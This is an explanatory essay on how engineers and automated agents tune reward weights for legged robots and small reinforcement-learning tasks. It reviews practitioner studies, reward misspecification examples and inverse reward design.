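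The paper also counts both single-weight changes in Wave 10 as improvements, although they gave errors of 0.271 and 0.275, compared with 0.27 for the run they started from. Combining these changes with a stronger tilt penalty lowered the error to 0.266, and the air-time change lowered it by another 0.003.

Khandelwal and Gupta consider the final result well established because they reproduced it five times on three graphics cards, although they name only three runs. The total reward of the last repeat matches the original to the decimal, and an earlier repeat of exp052 gave exactly the same error as its original. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, simulations of rigid robots with the same seed, hardware and software version give identical results. All four cards in the workstation were the same model. Khandelwal and Gupta don't mention random seeds, but in Isaac Lab's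 *Source code for isaaclab_rl.rsl_rl.rl_cfg*, the settings file for one of its training libraries, the default seed is 42.

The repeats probably shared a seed, because runs with different seeds would rarely agree so closely. If velocity error varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.005, three runs would round to the same thousandth about once in 270 tries. If the repeats did share a seed, they show that the calculation is reproducible, but not that the weights would work as well with another seed.

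A long search also tends to pick lucky runs. If a dozen equally good settings differed only by chance, with the same standard deviation of 0.005, the best would on average be about 0.008 below the mean, which is as large as the entire improvement from 0.271 to 0.263.

The values the paper lists for gait, stability, tracking, air time and contact force allow 1,008 combinations. The campaign had just over 70 runs, many of which tested something else, yet the paper concludes that the agent searched the possible settings thoroughly. The late search mostly varied one weight at a time around the best setting, so it may have missed a better combination.

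The larger effects are more believable. Several runs with harsh penalties collapsed, while moderate penalties produced walking. But the weights of −10 on height and tilt can't have caused the collapse alone, because the best runs used them too. One difference is that the contact-force weight was ten times as large in the collapsed run. In the best run, contact force was the largest penalty, at about −0.4, while tracking added nearly 9. With ten times the weight, the same contacts would have subtracted about 4. The later runs also had stronger gait and tracking terms, and the paper doesn't report a test that separates their effects from that of the contact-force weight.

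### Computer time and human time

Khandelwal and Gupta don't report how many hours the person spent supervising the agent. Figures for tuning by hand are also scarce, and they often combine the computer's training time with the time a person spends watching, thinking and editing.

Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that designing and tuning the reward and starting positions for ANYmal's walking policies took about two days for someone who understood both the task and reinforcement learning. At four hours per training run, one computer could complete at most twelve consecutive runs in that time. The policy for getting up after a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was as simple as the other tasks, but making the movement safe was harder. The reward had to discourage hard impacts, fast leg swings and collisions with fragile parts, which are not very intuitive to express as penalties.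 The person who trained this policy had also never worked with a real robot.

These estimates cover only part of the project. The team also spent more than a week tuning an analytical model of the motors, but policies trained with it fell before completing a step on the real robot. The team succeeded with a small neural network trained on motor measurements. The data took less than four minutes to collect, and choosing the network's inputs often took less than a day. Once the simulation was accurate enough, the policy for getting up succeeded on its first attempt on hardware. Relaxing the limits on joint speed then raised its success rate to 100%.

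Miller, who works on robot hands and arms, describes "endless months" of tuning reward weights and trying different combinations of terms. On the first project, Miller spent nine months learning the tools and finding a question, then another nine doing the work and writing the paper. The project's log contains nearly 7,000 runs, or about thirteen a day if spread over the full eighteen months. The total doesn't show how many of these runs tested weights, and some probably tested learner settings, seeds or bug fixes.

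Miller can now iterate on a new task in a day, whereas the first one took months. Computers have not improved nearly that much over that period, so most of the difference probably comes from experience and reusable code. These may also explain much of the gap between Miller's eighteen months and Hwangbo and colleagues' two days, since their estimate is for a knowledgeable person with a working simulator, while Miller's includes learning the field. The tasks also differ, since Miller's robots have to handle objects as well as move.

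Slow training can limit how carefully people test their rewards. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained biomechanical models of people on tasks such as pointing at a target, and each run took 12 to 72 hours. Because early results varied little, the researchers cut the number of repetitions to three for some rewards and one for others. Five repetitions at 72 hours each would have taken one machine 15 days per reward.

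Faster training doesn't reduce the time a person spends on a tuning campaign. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to inspect each policy and choose the next change. A campaign of 70 runs then takes just under 12 hours of the engineer's attention. At four hours per run, training on one graphics card takes 280 hours, and the engineer is busy for 4% of each cycle of training and inspection. At the 15 minutes per run that Seo and colleagues need, training takes 17.5 hours, and the engineer is busy for 40% of each cycle. Automatic sweeps, which train policies with many different settings, save the engineer from choosing each change, but someone still has to judge the policies.

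### Weights handed down from robot to robot

Experienced engineers save much of this time by starting from an old reward. The table compares the Lite3 weights from earlier with those that *Bridging the Gap* lists for the A1, Go1 and Go2, three quadrupeds from another manufacturer, Unitree.

| Reward term | Lite3 | A1, Go1 and Go2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-velocity tracking | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Yaw-rate tracking | 0.5 | 0.75 |
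| Vertical velocity | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Torque | −0.00001 | −0.0002 |

Four penalties have the same weight in both columns. Two teams are unlikely to have arrived at −0.00000025 independently, so the numbers probably have a common origin. The Lite3 project built on Legged Gym, the code that Rudin and colleagues published. But the tracking weights in the second column are 50% larger, so the four penalties are a third weaker relative to tracking on the Unitree robots.

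Other projects state openly that they borrowed reward terms. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) kept the general structure of Legged Gym's reward and added a penalty on foot forces to improve the gait and make the steps quieter. The final training took about three hours on one consumer graphics card, not counting the years of work behind the borrowed terms. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines Legged Gym's terms with new ones and some that the same team introduced in an earlier project. It trains separate policies for standing (4,000 rounds), flat ground (20,000) and rough ground (40,000). Changing a term that all three use would mean repeating all 64,000 rounds.

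Borrowed rewards also tend to grow, because adding a term is the easiest response to a new fault. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) warn that repeated small changes and additions lead to "ever-more cumbersome reward functions". Their two-legged robot, Cassie, could step in place, but its pelvis shook. They replaced the reward with one for keeping the pelvis steady and matching the commanded speed, which was zero, and continued training. Cassie learned to stand still, because the new reward didn't require stepping.

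Xie and colleagues then trained a policy on the new reward while also making it imitate 3,000 recorded examples of the old policy's actions. The resulting policy stepped with a much steadier pelvis. The earlier failed attempt shows that removing a term from an inherited reward is risky, because the term may be the only thing maintaining a behavior everyone takes for granted, and the person who inherits the reward may not know that.

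### What experienced engineers recognize

Judging how large each reward term should be is one of the easier parts of the skill to write down. *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023) trained a humanoid to walk by following reference motions. The researchers adjusted the weights until all the positive reward terms had roughly equal averages over an episode. When the imitation weight was lower, the robot quickly earned reward for following velocity commands, but its imitation score stopped rising and its gait looked unnatural. Equal averages are easy to check in a log, but the rule worked for one set-up. NVIDIA's tips recommend giving the task the highest weight instead.

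Engineers also learn to recognize runs that won't recover. Stopping a four-hour run after twenty minutes saves more than three and a half hours, but the same numbers can mean different things at different stages of training. At round 50 in Jahany's log, every episode ended in a fall, as in the dead policy above, yet that robot later learned to stay up. Khandelwal and Gupta's agent stopped frozen and clearly unproductive runs to free the graphics cards, so some settings never had a full test.

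The most valuable skill may be knowing when to leave the weights alone. In *Yuna*, a set of notes on a legged robot, Sood reports that no amount of reward tuning made the robot walk. The file describing the robot's body collapsed a foot joint, and some of the most important reward terms didn't work properly. Plotting each term separately helped Sood avoid further random changes.

Menlo's humanoid oscillated violently on startup. The team found that the policy behaved like an underdamped control system, one that keeps swinging past its target, and then examined the connection between the policy and the robot. In its reward documentation, Menlo also warns against rewarding movements that require sensors or joint range the robot lacks, or forces it can't produce quickly enough. Raising the weight on such a reward won't make the movement possible.

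Experts don't always suspect the same cause when a robot won't learn. Morgenstein says that when labs struggle with reinforcement learning, the usual reason is a poor model of the robot, and he considers the standard PPO settings generally good. Miller's weeks of trouble with a basic task came from the learner's settings. Their experience comes from different work, and a new manipulation task may not have the well-tested settings that walking robots do. A beginner can't easily tell which advice applies.

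### What a table of weights leaves out

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) write that success often depends on the designer's expertise. They suspect that many well-known results involved a lot of trial and error that the papers don't describe. They report trying five hand-designed rewards to get a six-legged robot with wheels to stand up. None brought it to the target pose, though they acknowledge that another reward might have worked. The paper includes these failures as a comparison for a new method, whereas a paper that presents a successful gait has no such reason to include the rewards that didn't work.

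Much of the reasoning is also hard to record, and few people try outside controlled studies that ask experts to explain their strategies aloud. An engineer may watch a video, feel that the steps look heavy and change a number, leaving only the new number as a record. Even a willing expert may be able to say only that a choice worked, as with Morgenstein's favourite set of terms. Khandelwal and Gupta had a more complete record partly because their project kept summaries of each wave, error traces and later analyses alongside the code.

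Publishing every set of weights would help only partly. *Cyclops Reorient* lists fourteen runs for a robot hand that turns an object. In each of the first eleven, the researchers changed only one or two weights from the default. The weight for aligning the object ranges from 30 to 150, and the penalty called "cage escape" from −100 to −5. The tables give the weights and job number of each run, but not how well the hand performed.

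Run 7 changes two weights by large amounts and has the second-lowest job number, so the researchers probably tried it before most of the small changes listed above it. They later continued that run, and most of the later runs use similar weights. It presumably looked promising, but the tables don't give the reason. The researchers also changed the learner's exploration settings and which parts of the hand count as touching the object, so the weights alone would not be enough to reproduce the experiment.

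A newcomer can't always rely on a published table of weights, because it may omit the units, the motor gains, the conditions that end an episode or changes made during training. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, the weight for termination starts large and shrinks to zero as the robot stays up longer, so a single number can't describe it. The same reward has one term for time in the air and another against jumping. Together they produce higher steps with a foot still on the ground, but someone who copies only the first term may get a robot that hops.

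A list of final weights also doesn't show how far each one can move before the gait fails. DHAV1's best reward used −10 for both trunk height and tilt, but so did the run where every episode ended with the robot's trunk on the ground. A reader who saw only the best reward might conclude that such strong penalties are safe.

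## What went wrong when experts tuned rewards in a controlled study

Booth and colleagues, who also ran the survey of 24 practitioners, asked 30 people to think aloud while tuning a reward for an hour, and recorded their reasons for changing it. The task was small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward, which nobody can do for a walking robot. More than half submitted a reward that favored the wrong behavior in the hardest version of the task.

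### A gridworld with four numbers to set

The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, comes from the 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto that distinguished reward from fitness. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the creature isn't thirsty, and each meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so the creature should eat until it gets thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

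The reward depends only on whether the creature is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so participants set four numbers. Booth and colleagues list them in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives 1 for every step without hunger, so its undiscounted total equals the task metric. Any such reward is also a weighted sum of four terms, each equal to 1 in a different one of the four states and 0 in the others.

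The participants were seventeen doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. Taking a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, so "expert" here doesn't imply years of practice.

Participants worked in a computer notebook, where they chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings before starting training. The notebook plotted the steps without hunger, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the creature spent its time. Participants could also watch the trained creature. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best configuration. They received $40, plus $10 if the configuration ranked in the top ten when the researchers trained it again. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the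 researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

### What they submitted

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Tried at least two rewards | 28 of 30 |
| Shaped the reward | 29 of 30 |
| Submitted a reward valid in the easier layouts | 25 of 30 |
| Submitted a reward valid in the hardest layouts, six-by-six grid | 4 of 12 |
| Submitted a reward valid in the hardest layouts, four-by-four grid | 10 of 18 |

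Shaping means rewarding things that help the creature learn, such as quenching its thirst, in addition to the goal itself. Participants didn't need shaping, because every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. They had a reason to try it, though, because shaped rewards often speed up learning in this gridworld. But when Booth and colleagues later trained creatures on 107 rewards that participants had written, [0, 0, 1, 1] did best under two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C.

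To decide whether a reward was valid, the researchers computed the best policy for it rather than using the one the participant's algorithm had found. The reward passed if this policy kept the creature fed for as many steps as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. The computation used the participant's discount factor, so some rewards may have failed because that factor gave distant food too little weight. The pass rates don't separate these failures from those caused by badly chosen reward values.

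The easier layouts put food and water in neighboring corners, as few as three steps apart on the small grid. The hardest layout puts them in opposite corners, nine steps apart on the small grid and 16 on the large one. Of the 30 rewards, 14 (47%) were valid in the hardest layout.

The notebook made this weakness easy to miss. It placed the food and water in new random corners for each training run and kept them there throughout. A third of the possible layouts have food and water in opposite corners, so a participant who trained four times had about a one in five chance of never seeing such a layout. A participant who changed a number and saw the score rise also couldn't tell whether the new reward was better or the food had moved closer to the water.

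### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Participant 25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Knox, a co-author of the study, matches these numbers to the participant's explanation in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Being both hungry and thirsty was worst, so it got −1. "Being not thirsty is better than being not hungry", so the creature got 0.3 when only hungry and −0.35 when only thirsty. Being neither was best and got the maximum of 1.

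Each judgement sounds reasonable, but the learner adds up the reward over all the steps. A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, so it receives 0.3 at every step:

200 × 0.3 = 60

Booth and colleagues found that drinking indefinitely is the best policy under this reward. The table compares this policy with looking for food when the two corners are nine steps apart. The calculation is rough. It ignores discounting, uses average behavior, and assumes that the creature heads for the food whenever it isn't thirsty and for the water whenever it is.

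| State | Reward per step | Steps when foraging | Total when foraging | Steps when drinking | Total when drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 79 | −79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 | 76 | 22.8 | 200 | 60 |
| Only thirsty | −0.35 | 4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 41 | 41.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 200 | −16.6 | 200 | 60 |

Foraging keeps the creature fed for about 45 steps, while drinking never feeds it, yet drinking earns far more reward. On about 61% of its trips, the foraging creature gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back, losing 1 at every step until it drinks. When food and water are only three steps apart, foraging earns about 64, slightly more than drinking. A participant who tested this reward only in an easy layout like this one might see nothing wrong.

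Changing the 0.3 to 0 removes the reward for the state that the creature exploits, but drinking still earns more than foraging (0 against roughly −40). With the other three numbers unchanged, the reward for being only hungry has to fall below about −0.32 before foraging earns more. The penalty for being both hungry and thirsty looked harmless for a single moment, but it applies throughout every long walk back to the water.

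The participant could have kept the same ranking of the four states and avoided the problem by choosing different numbers. The reward [−0.01, 0.01, 0, 1] ranks them the same way, but under it foraging earns about 41 and drinking only 2. These totals depend on how large the numbers are relative to each other and how many steps the creature spends in each state.

Quenching thirst is only a means to eating, but participant 25 rewarded it as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends makes the optimized policy perform poorly on the real goal.

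Most participants (83%) described ranking states by how good they were, while only 30% noted that rewards accumulate or that how often the creature visits a state matters. Booth and colleagues think overlooking accumulation was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They infer this from the transcripts and didn't test whether participants who thought about totals would do better.

Knowing about accumulation did not always prevent the mistake. Participant 23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the creature would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet their own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that state. By the same rough calculation, foraging earns 124 and drinking 100 when the food and water corners are three steps apart, but at nine steps foraging earns only 77. This agrees with Booth and colleagues'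 finding that the reward is valid when food and water are in neighboring corners and invalid when they are far apart.

Adding up the reward for two imagined runs would have exposed both errors in a few minutes, without any training. Practitioners seem to do this rarely. Of the 24 surveyed, only two reported scoring example runs when they evaluated a reward, while 18 reported watching the trained policy.

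### How they chose their numbers

Booth and colleagues condensed the transcripts into 990 short summaries, then grouped these into 212 narrow themes and those into ten broad ones. They found six strategies for setting up the reward and the learner: folklore, intuition, trial and error, hypotheses, random choice and reasoning. Many participants switched between several strategies.

Participant 25 relied on folklore when choosing a factor that multiplies the whole reward, saying, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". Participant 27 reasoned that this factor should be very large because the creature might rarely find food. Participant 28 gave the best and worst states 1 and −1, then said of a remaining value, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value", which the paper gives as an example of trial and error.

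About half of the participants named a specific error at least once before changing the reward. Participant 5, for instance, realized that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large because the creature would incur it all the way back to the water. Participant 25 needed to reason about their reward in this way. Experienced robot engineers also trace faults to a single reward term, but they work from a rollout, while participant 5 imagined the run.

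### Better rewards that participants abandoned

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had "overfit" their rewards, that is, adapted them to one algorithm or group of settings at the expense of others. They trained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using standard versions of the algorithms PPO, A2C and DDQN. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one algorithm.

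"Much better" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of four more per 200-step episode. This threshold is fairly low, and an abandoned reward could meet it with any one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged the results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had abandoned a reward that was better by the same margin.

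The test also didn't use the algorithm and settings that each participant had submitted with the reward. Participants knew that the researchers would judge them on that combination, so they had no reason to look for a reward that worked with every algorithm. Proving overfitting in the full sense would also require showing that the final reward beat the abandoned one under the participant's own set-up, which this test did not check. The result is good evidence that a reward chosen in one set-up can be a poor choice in another, but it doesn't prove that 15 people chose badly for their task.

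Participant 20 was an extreme case. With DDQN, the creature stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode under the abandoned reward, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], but for only about 0.2 under the final one, [−5, 15, 5, 100]. Divided by 100, the final reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is not very different from the abandoned one. Much of the gap may therefore come from the size of the numbers, which can disrupt a value network's training even when the ratios are sensible.

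A larger experiment without participants tested how well rewards carry over from one set-up to another. Booth and colleagues trained a simple algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the creature spent without hunger during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the learner's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 in every comparison. At 0.12, two rewards chosen at random keep the same order in both rankings only about 56% of the time. For example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept the creature fed roughly seven times as often with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99, averaged over 1,000 further runs.

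These low correlations describe the whole collection, including many rewards that no careful person would choose, and chance differences between runs lower them further. The best rewards carried over somewhat better. The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] won at a discount factor of 0.99, and in repeated tests it also did about as well as the winner at 0.5 and clearly beat the winner at 0.8. But with a higher learning rate, it fell well behind the best reward there. So some rewards still work well after a change of discount factor, but an engineer can't assume that a reward will work equally well after a change to the learner.

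### Similar studies before and after

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) reused the four-by-four grid in a study of 11 practitioners. They showed participants pairs of rewards, taken or adapted from those written in the earlier study, and asked which better matched an expert's preferences. Without further help, participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, while three got every choice right.

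This supports the earlier finding that people struggle to predict behavior from four numbers. But the participants didn't train anything, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they would have corrected their mistakes after seeing a rollout. The researchers also deliberately included rewards that rank states by their immediate appeal, which may have made the choices harder than usual. Booth and Knox co-wrote this paper too, so it is not an independent replication.

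More weights don't seem to make the job easier. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners without extra help tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. They adjusted the weights about 50 times each, but their final rewards led to landings on the pad in only 20% of runs.

An earlier study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), came closer to robotics. Sixty online workers used sliders to set four weights that controlled how a simulated seven-joint arm treated a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They saw the path the arm should take and tried to reproduce it. They took less time when they could tune separate weights for each room than when one set had to work in all of them. Across this study and a similar one in gridworlds with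 30 people, tuning separately took an average of 51% less time. A planner calculated the arm's path directly, so participants didn't have to contend with a learner that might fail.

The layouts caused similar trouble in Hungry-Thirsty, where one reward had to work at every distance between food and water. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) describes this as how reward design normally goes: a designer picks a reward, eventually meets an unusual environment where it encourages the wrong behavior, and revises it.

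### How far the results carry over to robots

The arithmetic behind participant 25's mistake applies to any robot whose learner maximizes the sum of rewards over time. A quadruped that stands still when told to walk slowly has the same problem as the creature at the water.

Published rewards for self-driving cars contain similar errors. Knox compared a drive that crashes halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return. For example, if a car gains 1 for each of four stretches of road it covers before crashing and loses 1 for the crash, the drive totals 3 and staying parked totals 0. A completed drive may still earn the most, so this flaw needn't harm a policy that can always finish. It matters when an imperfect policy has to trade progress against the risk of a crash.

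The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The participants had under an hour, and a full PPO training run took almost seven minutes on the researchers' own computer. At that speed, about eight runs would have filled the whole session, leaving no time to think about the results. Hwangbo and colleagues could do at most twelve runs in their two days on one computer, which isn't many more, but they had much longer to study each result. Robot engineers also often start from weights that worked on another robot, while the participants started from scratch.

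Robot training also usually avoids the problem of a single fixed layout. Thousands of simulated robots practice at once with different commands, and often on different ground, so a single run is more likely to reveal a reward that works only in easy conditions. The engineer still has to check the hard conditions separately, because an average over all commands can hide a robot's failure to follow slow ones.

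In other ways the participants had an easier job than a robot engineer. They set four numbers instead of fourteen or more, and they could see the exact task metric in the notebook throughout training. A robot engineer has partial measures such as velocity error and has to judge the gait by eye. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of humanoid clips agreed only weakly with the benchmark score. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of judging forward speed by eye when the gait is poor.

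The biggest difference is in how well one can check whether a reward is valid. Booth and colleagues could compute the best policy for each reward, so they could tell when endless drinking would earn the most reward, even if the participant's own creature had learned to eat. No one can compute the best policy for a quadruped with twelve joints and fourteen reward terms, so the engineer sees only the policy that one learner found in one training run. A reward may look sound because the learner never found a bad behavior that earned more reward, and the fault may appear only after longer training or a change of algorithm.

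## What tuned weights say about the designer's intent

Tuning ends with a policy that walks acceptably and a list of weights. The way engineers arrive at those weights doesn't justify reading them as a statement of what the engineer wants. For example, a weight of −1 on collisions doesn't show that the engineer considers a collision exactly as bad as losing one step of perfect tracking.

### What a good gait proves about the weights

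Engineers stop tuning when the policy looks right and does well on a few task metrics. They don't usually check whether the reward would also rank other behaviors correctly, and most of those behaviors never appear in a rollout.

The policy also depends on much more than the weights, including the learner, the training length, the simulator and the information the network receives. Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of policy for the Lite3 with the same fourteen weights, on the same flat ground and with the same random variation in mass and friction. The policies differed in what extra information the network received and, in one case, in a correction to the motor torques. With the trunk at three times its normal mass, one kind of policy walked ten metres without falling in 64.5% of trials, averaged over five types of terrain. The others did so in 36.4%, 0.2% and 0% of trials, and an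 engineer who saw only the last of these results might have blamed the reward.

The final weights are therefore settings that produced acceptable behavior together with one learner and one simulator. To express the designer's intent, they would have to meet a much stronger condition. For any two policies π and π′,

w·J(π) > w·J(π′) exactly when the designer prefers π to π′

where J(π) is again the list of average discounted totals for each term. A campaign of 70 runs produces 70 policies and so 2,415 possible pairs, but engineers rarely score old policies with the final weights. Even if they did, they would be comparing only policies that their learner happened to find.

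*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured whether tuning by language models, instead of an engineer, moves a reward closer to a known standard, the benchmark's own reward. It used EPIC, a measure of how much two rewards differ that ignores changes with no effect on which policy is best. A distance of 0 means the same policies are optimal under both rewards, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. Four systems each revised their rewards over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks. Of the 40 combinations of system and task, the reward moved significantly closer to the benchmark's reward in one and further away in ten. The tuning still improved the trained policies, and a reward's distance from the benchmark's reward had almost no correlation with its policy's score (−0.08).

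The models' rewards were at a distance of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so they had limited room to get closer. The benchmark's reward is also only someone else's attempt to describe the task. But the result fits the argument well, because repeatedly selecting for better policies did not produce rewards that agreed more closely with the benchmark's.

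### Should a reward describe the goal or help the learner?

Following textbook advice would avoid some of this. Knox and colleagues cite nearly identical passages from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning. They condense the advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may capture many pieces and still lose the game.

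Of the 19 publications on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly broke this rule. One reward penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another kept a simulated racing car near the center of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this was one reason the car didn't take the best line.

Much of the Lite3 reward also breaks the rule, since nobody wants a foot to stay in the air for half a second for its own sake. But the line is harder to draw for robots than for chess, because how a robot moves can be part of its job. An owner may care about noise, worn gears and whether the robot frightens people.

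Barto also co-wrote the best-known argument for the opposite approach. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested 3,240 reward functions on a simple learner in the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld and measured how much of its 75,000-step lifetime it spent not hungry. The best reward function gave the learner −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither.

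The tuned reward is a strange description of the goal. The designer's measure counts every step without hunger equally and ignores thirst. The reward, however, is twice as high when a fed creature is thirsty as when it isn't, and 0.04 lower when a hungry creature is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best thirst-blind reward included such a penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and performance fell quickly when the penalty was much larger or smaller than 0.04.

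The negative numbers probably also helped by encouraging exploration. The learner started with estimates close to zero for every action. A small loss at each hungry step lowers the estimates for actions the creature has already tried, so untried actions look better. Rewards that were positive when the creature was fed and zero otherwise lack this effect, which Singh and colleagues suggest is why those rewards did very badly. The penalties therefore partly reflect the learner's starting estimates.

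Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the more general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The benefit depends on the limitation. In Booth and colleagues' later experiments with the same kind of gridworld, the plain reward [0, 0, 1, 1] did best under PPO and A2C, although it belongs to the class that had failed badly with the simple learner. The experiments differed in other ways too, but they show that a distortion that helps one learner need not help another.

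Sutton and Barto's rule concerns what a reward should mean, while Singh and colleagues' result concerns what makes a particular learner succeed. Engineers who tune weights from rollouts are adjusting the reward to make their learner succeed, usually without keeping a separate record of what the reward should mean. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight driving papers with clearly shaped rewards, and none explained which parts of the reward described the goal and which were there to help the learner.

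A tuned weight can also differ from the designer's intent because the designer made a mistake. Suppose a quadruped's reward has a weight of 1.0 on foot air time. The designer may want long steps, may have needed the term to get the learner to step at all, or may have misjudged how the term would affect the robot on stairs. A reader can't tell which from the table of weights.

### Treating the weights as evidence

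Tuned weights are evidence of the designer's intent, even if they are not a statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to use that evidence. It assumes that the designer has a true reward with weights w*, which nobody has written down, and chooses a substitute reward with weights w̃ by considering how the robot will behave in a training environment M. The method is called "inverse" because it works backwards from w̃ to w*. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes w* as something the designer knows only implicitly.

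The model gives the probability that a designer with true weights w* would choose w̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w*·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a run of the robot in M when it acts on the chosen weights w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the total of each term over that run. The expression in brackets is therefore the average score of the resulting behavior under the true weights. β describes how good the designer is at choosing. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the weights that lead to the best behavior. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

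P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

P(w*) is how plausible the true weights seemed before anyone saw the designer's choice.

Suppose an engineer can choose between weights that produce a level trot and weights that produce a tilted one. If the engineer cares about tilt, the level trot is worth 1.0 and the tilted one 0.6. If not, both are worth 1.0. With β = 5, an engineer who cares will choose the level trot 88% of the time, and one who doesn't will choose it 50% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the engineer choose the level trot should be about 64% confident that the engineer cares about tilt.

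Suppose the reward also includes a term that counts how often a foot hits a vertical surface, such as the front of a stair. The robot trains on a flat floor, so the count is zero for every gait, and weights of 0, −1 and −100 all lead to the same behavior. The probability of the engineer's choice is therefore the same whatever the true weight is, so the choice provides no evidence about that weight.

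Although no rollout had tested the weight, it can still change which gait scores higher if someone later trains the robot on stairs. Suppose a hurried gait earns 100 for tracking but hits five stairs, while a careful gait earns 90 and hits none. With a weight of −1 per hit, the hurried gait scores higher, 95 to 90, but with a weight of −10 its score drops to 50.

Terms that always rise and fall together cause a similar problem. In the earlier imagined step of brisk walking, the Lite3's squared joint accelerations added up to 100 times its squared torques. If that ratio held for every gait the robot tried, the two weights would affect training only through the torque weight plus 100 times the acceleration weight. The engineer could change both weights without seeing any difference, as long as that sum stayed the same.

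| Weights | Penalty without a load | Penalty with a load that doubles joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Torque −0.00001, acceleration −0.00000025 | 0.168 | 0.312 |
| Torque −0.000035, acceleration 0 | 0.168 | 0.672 |

A load makes the motors work harder even when the joints accelerate no faster, so it separates the two terms. With a load, the second penalty is more than twice the first, but nobody could have told the two lists apart using only rollouts without a load.

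Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simple grid maps. The designer rewarded a robot for reaching a target and for choosing dirt over grass, and the training map had no lava. The test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. Another robot worked out which true rewards were consistent with the designer's choice and planned for the worst of them, and it mostly avoided the lava. This method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The behavior used as evidence then depended on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out a true reward in terms of the raw measurements.

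In this model, the chosen weights affect what we infer about the designer's intent only through the behavior they produced in training. Two lists of weights that led to the same gait therefore provide the same evidence, even if the numbers differ. One approximation makes this explicit by replacing the reward with β imaginary demonstrations of the behavior from training.

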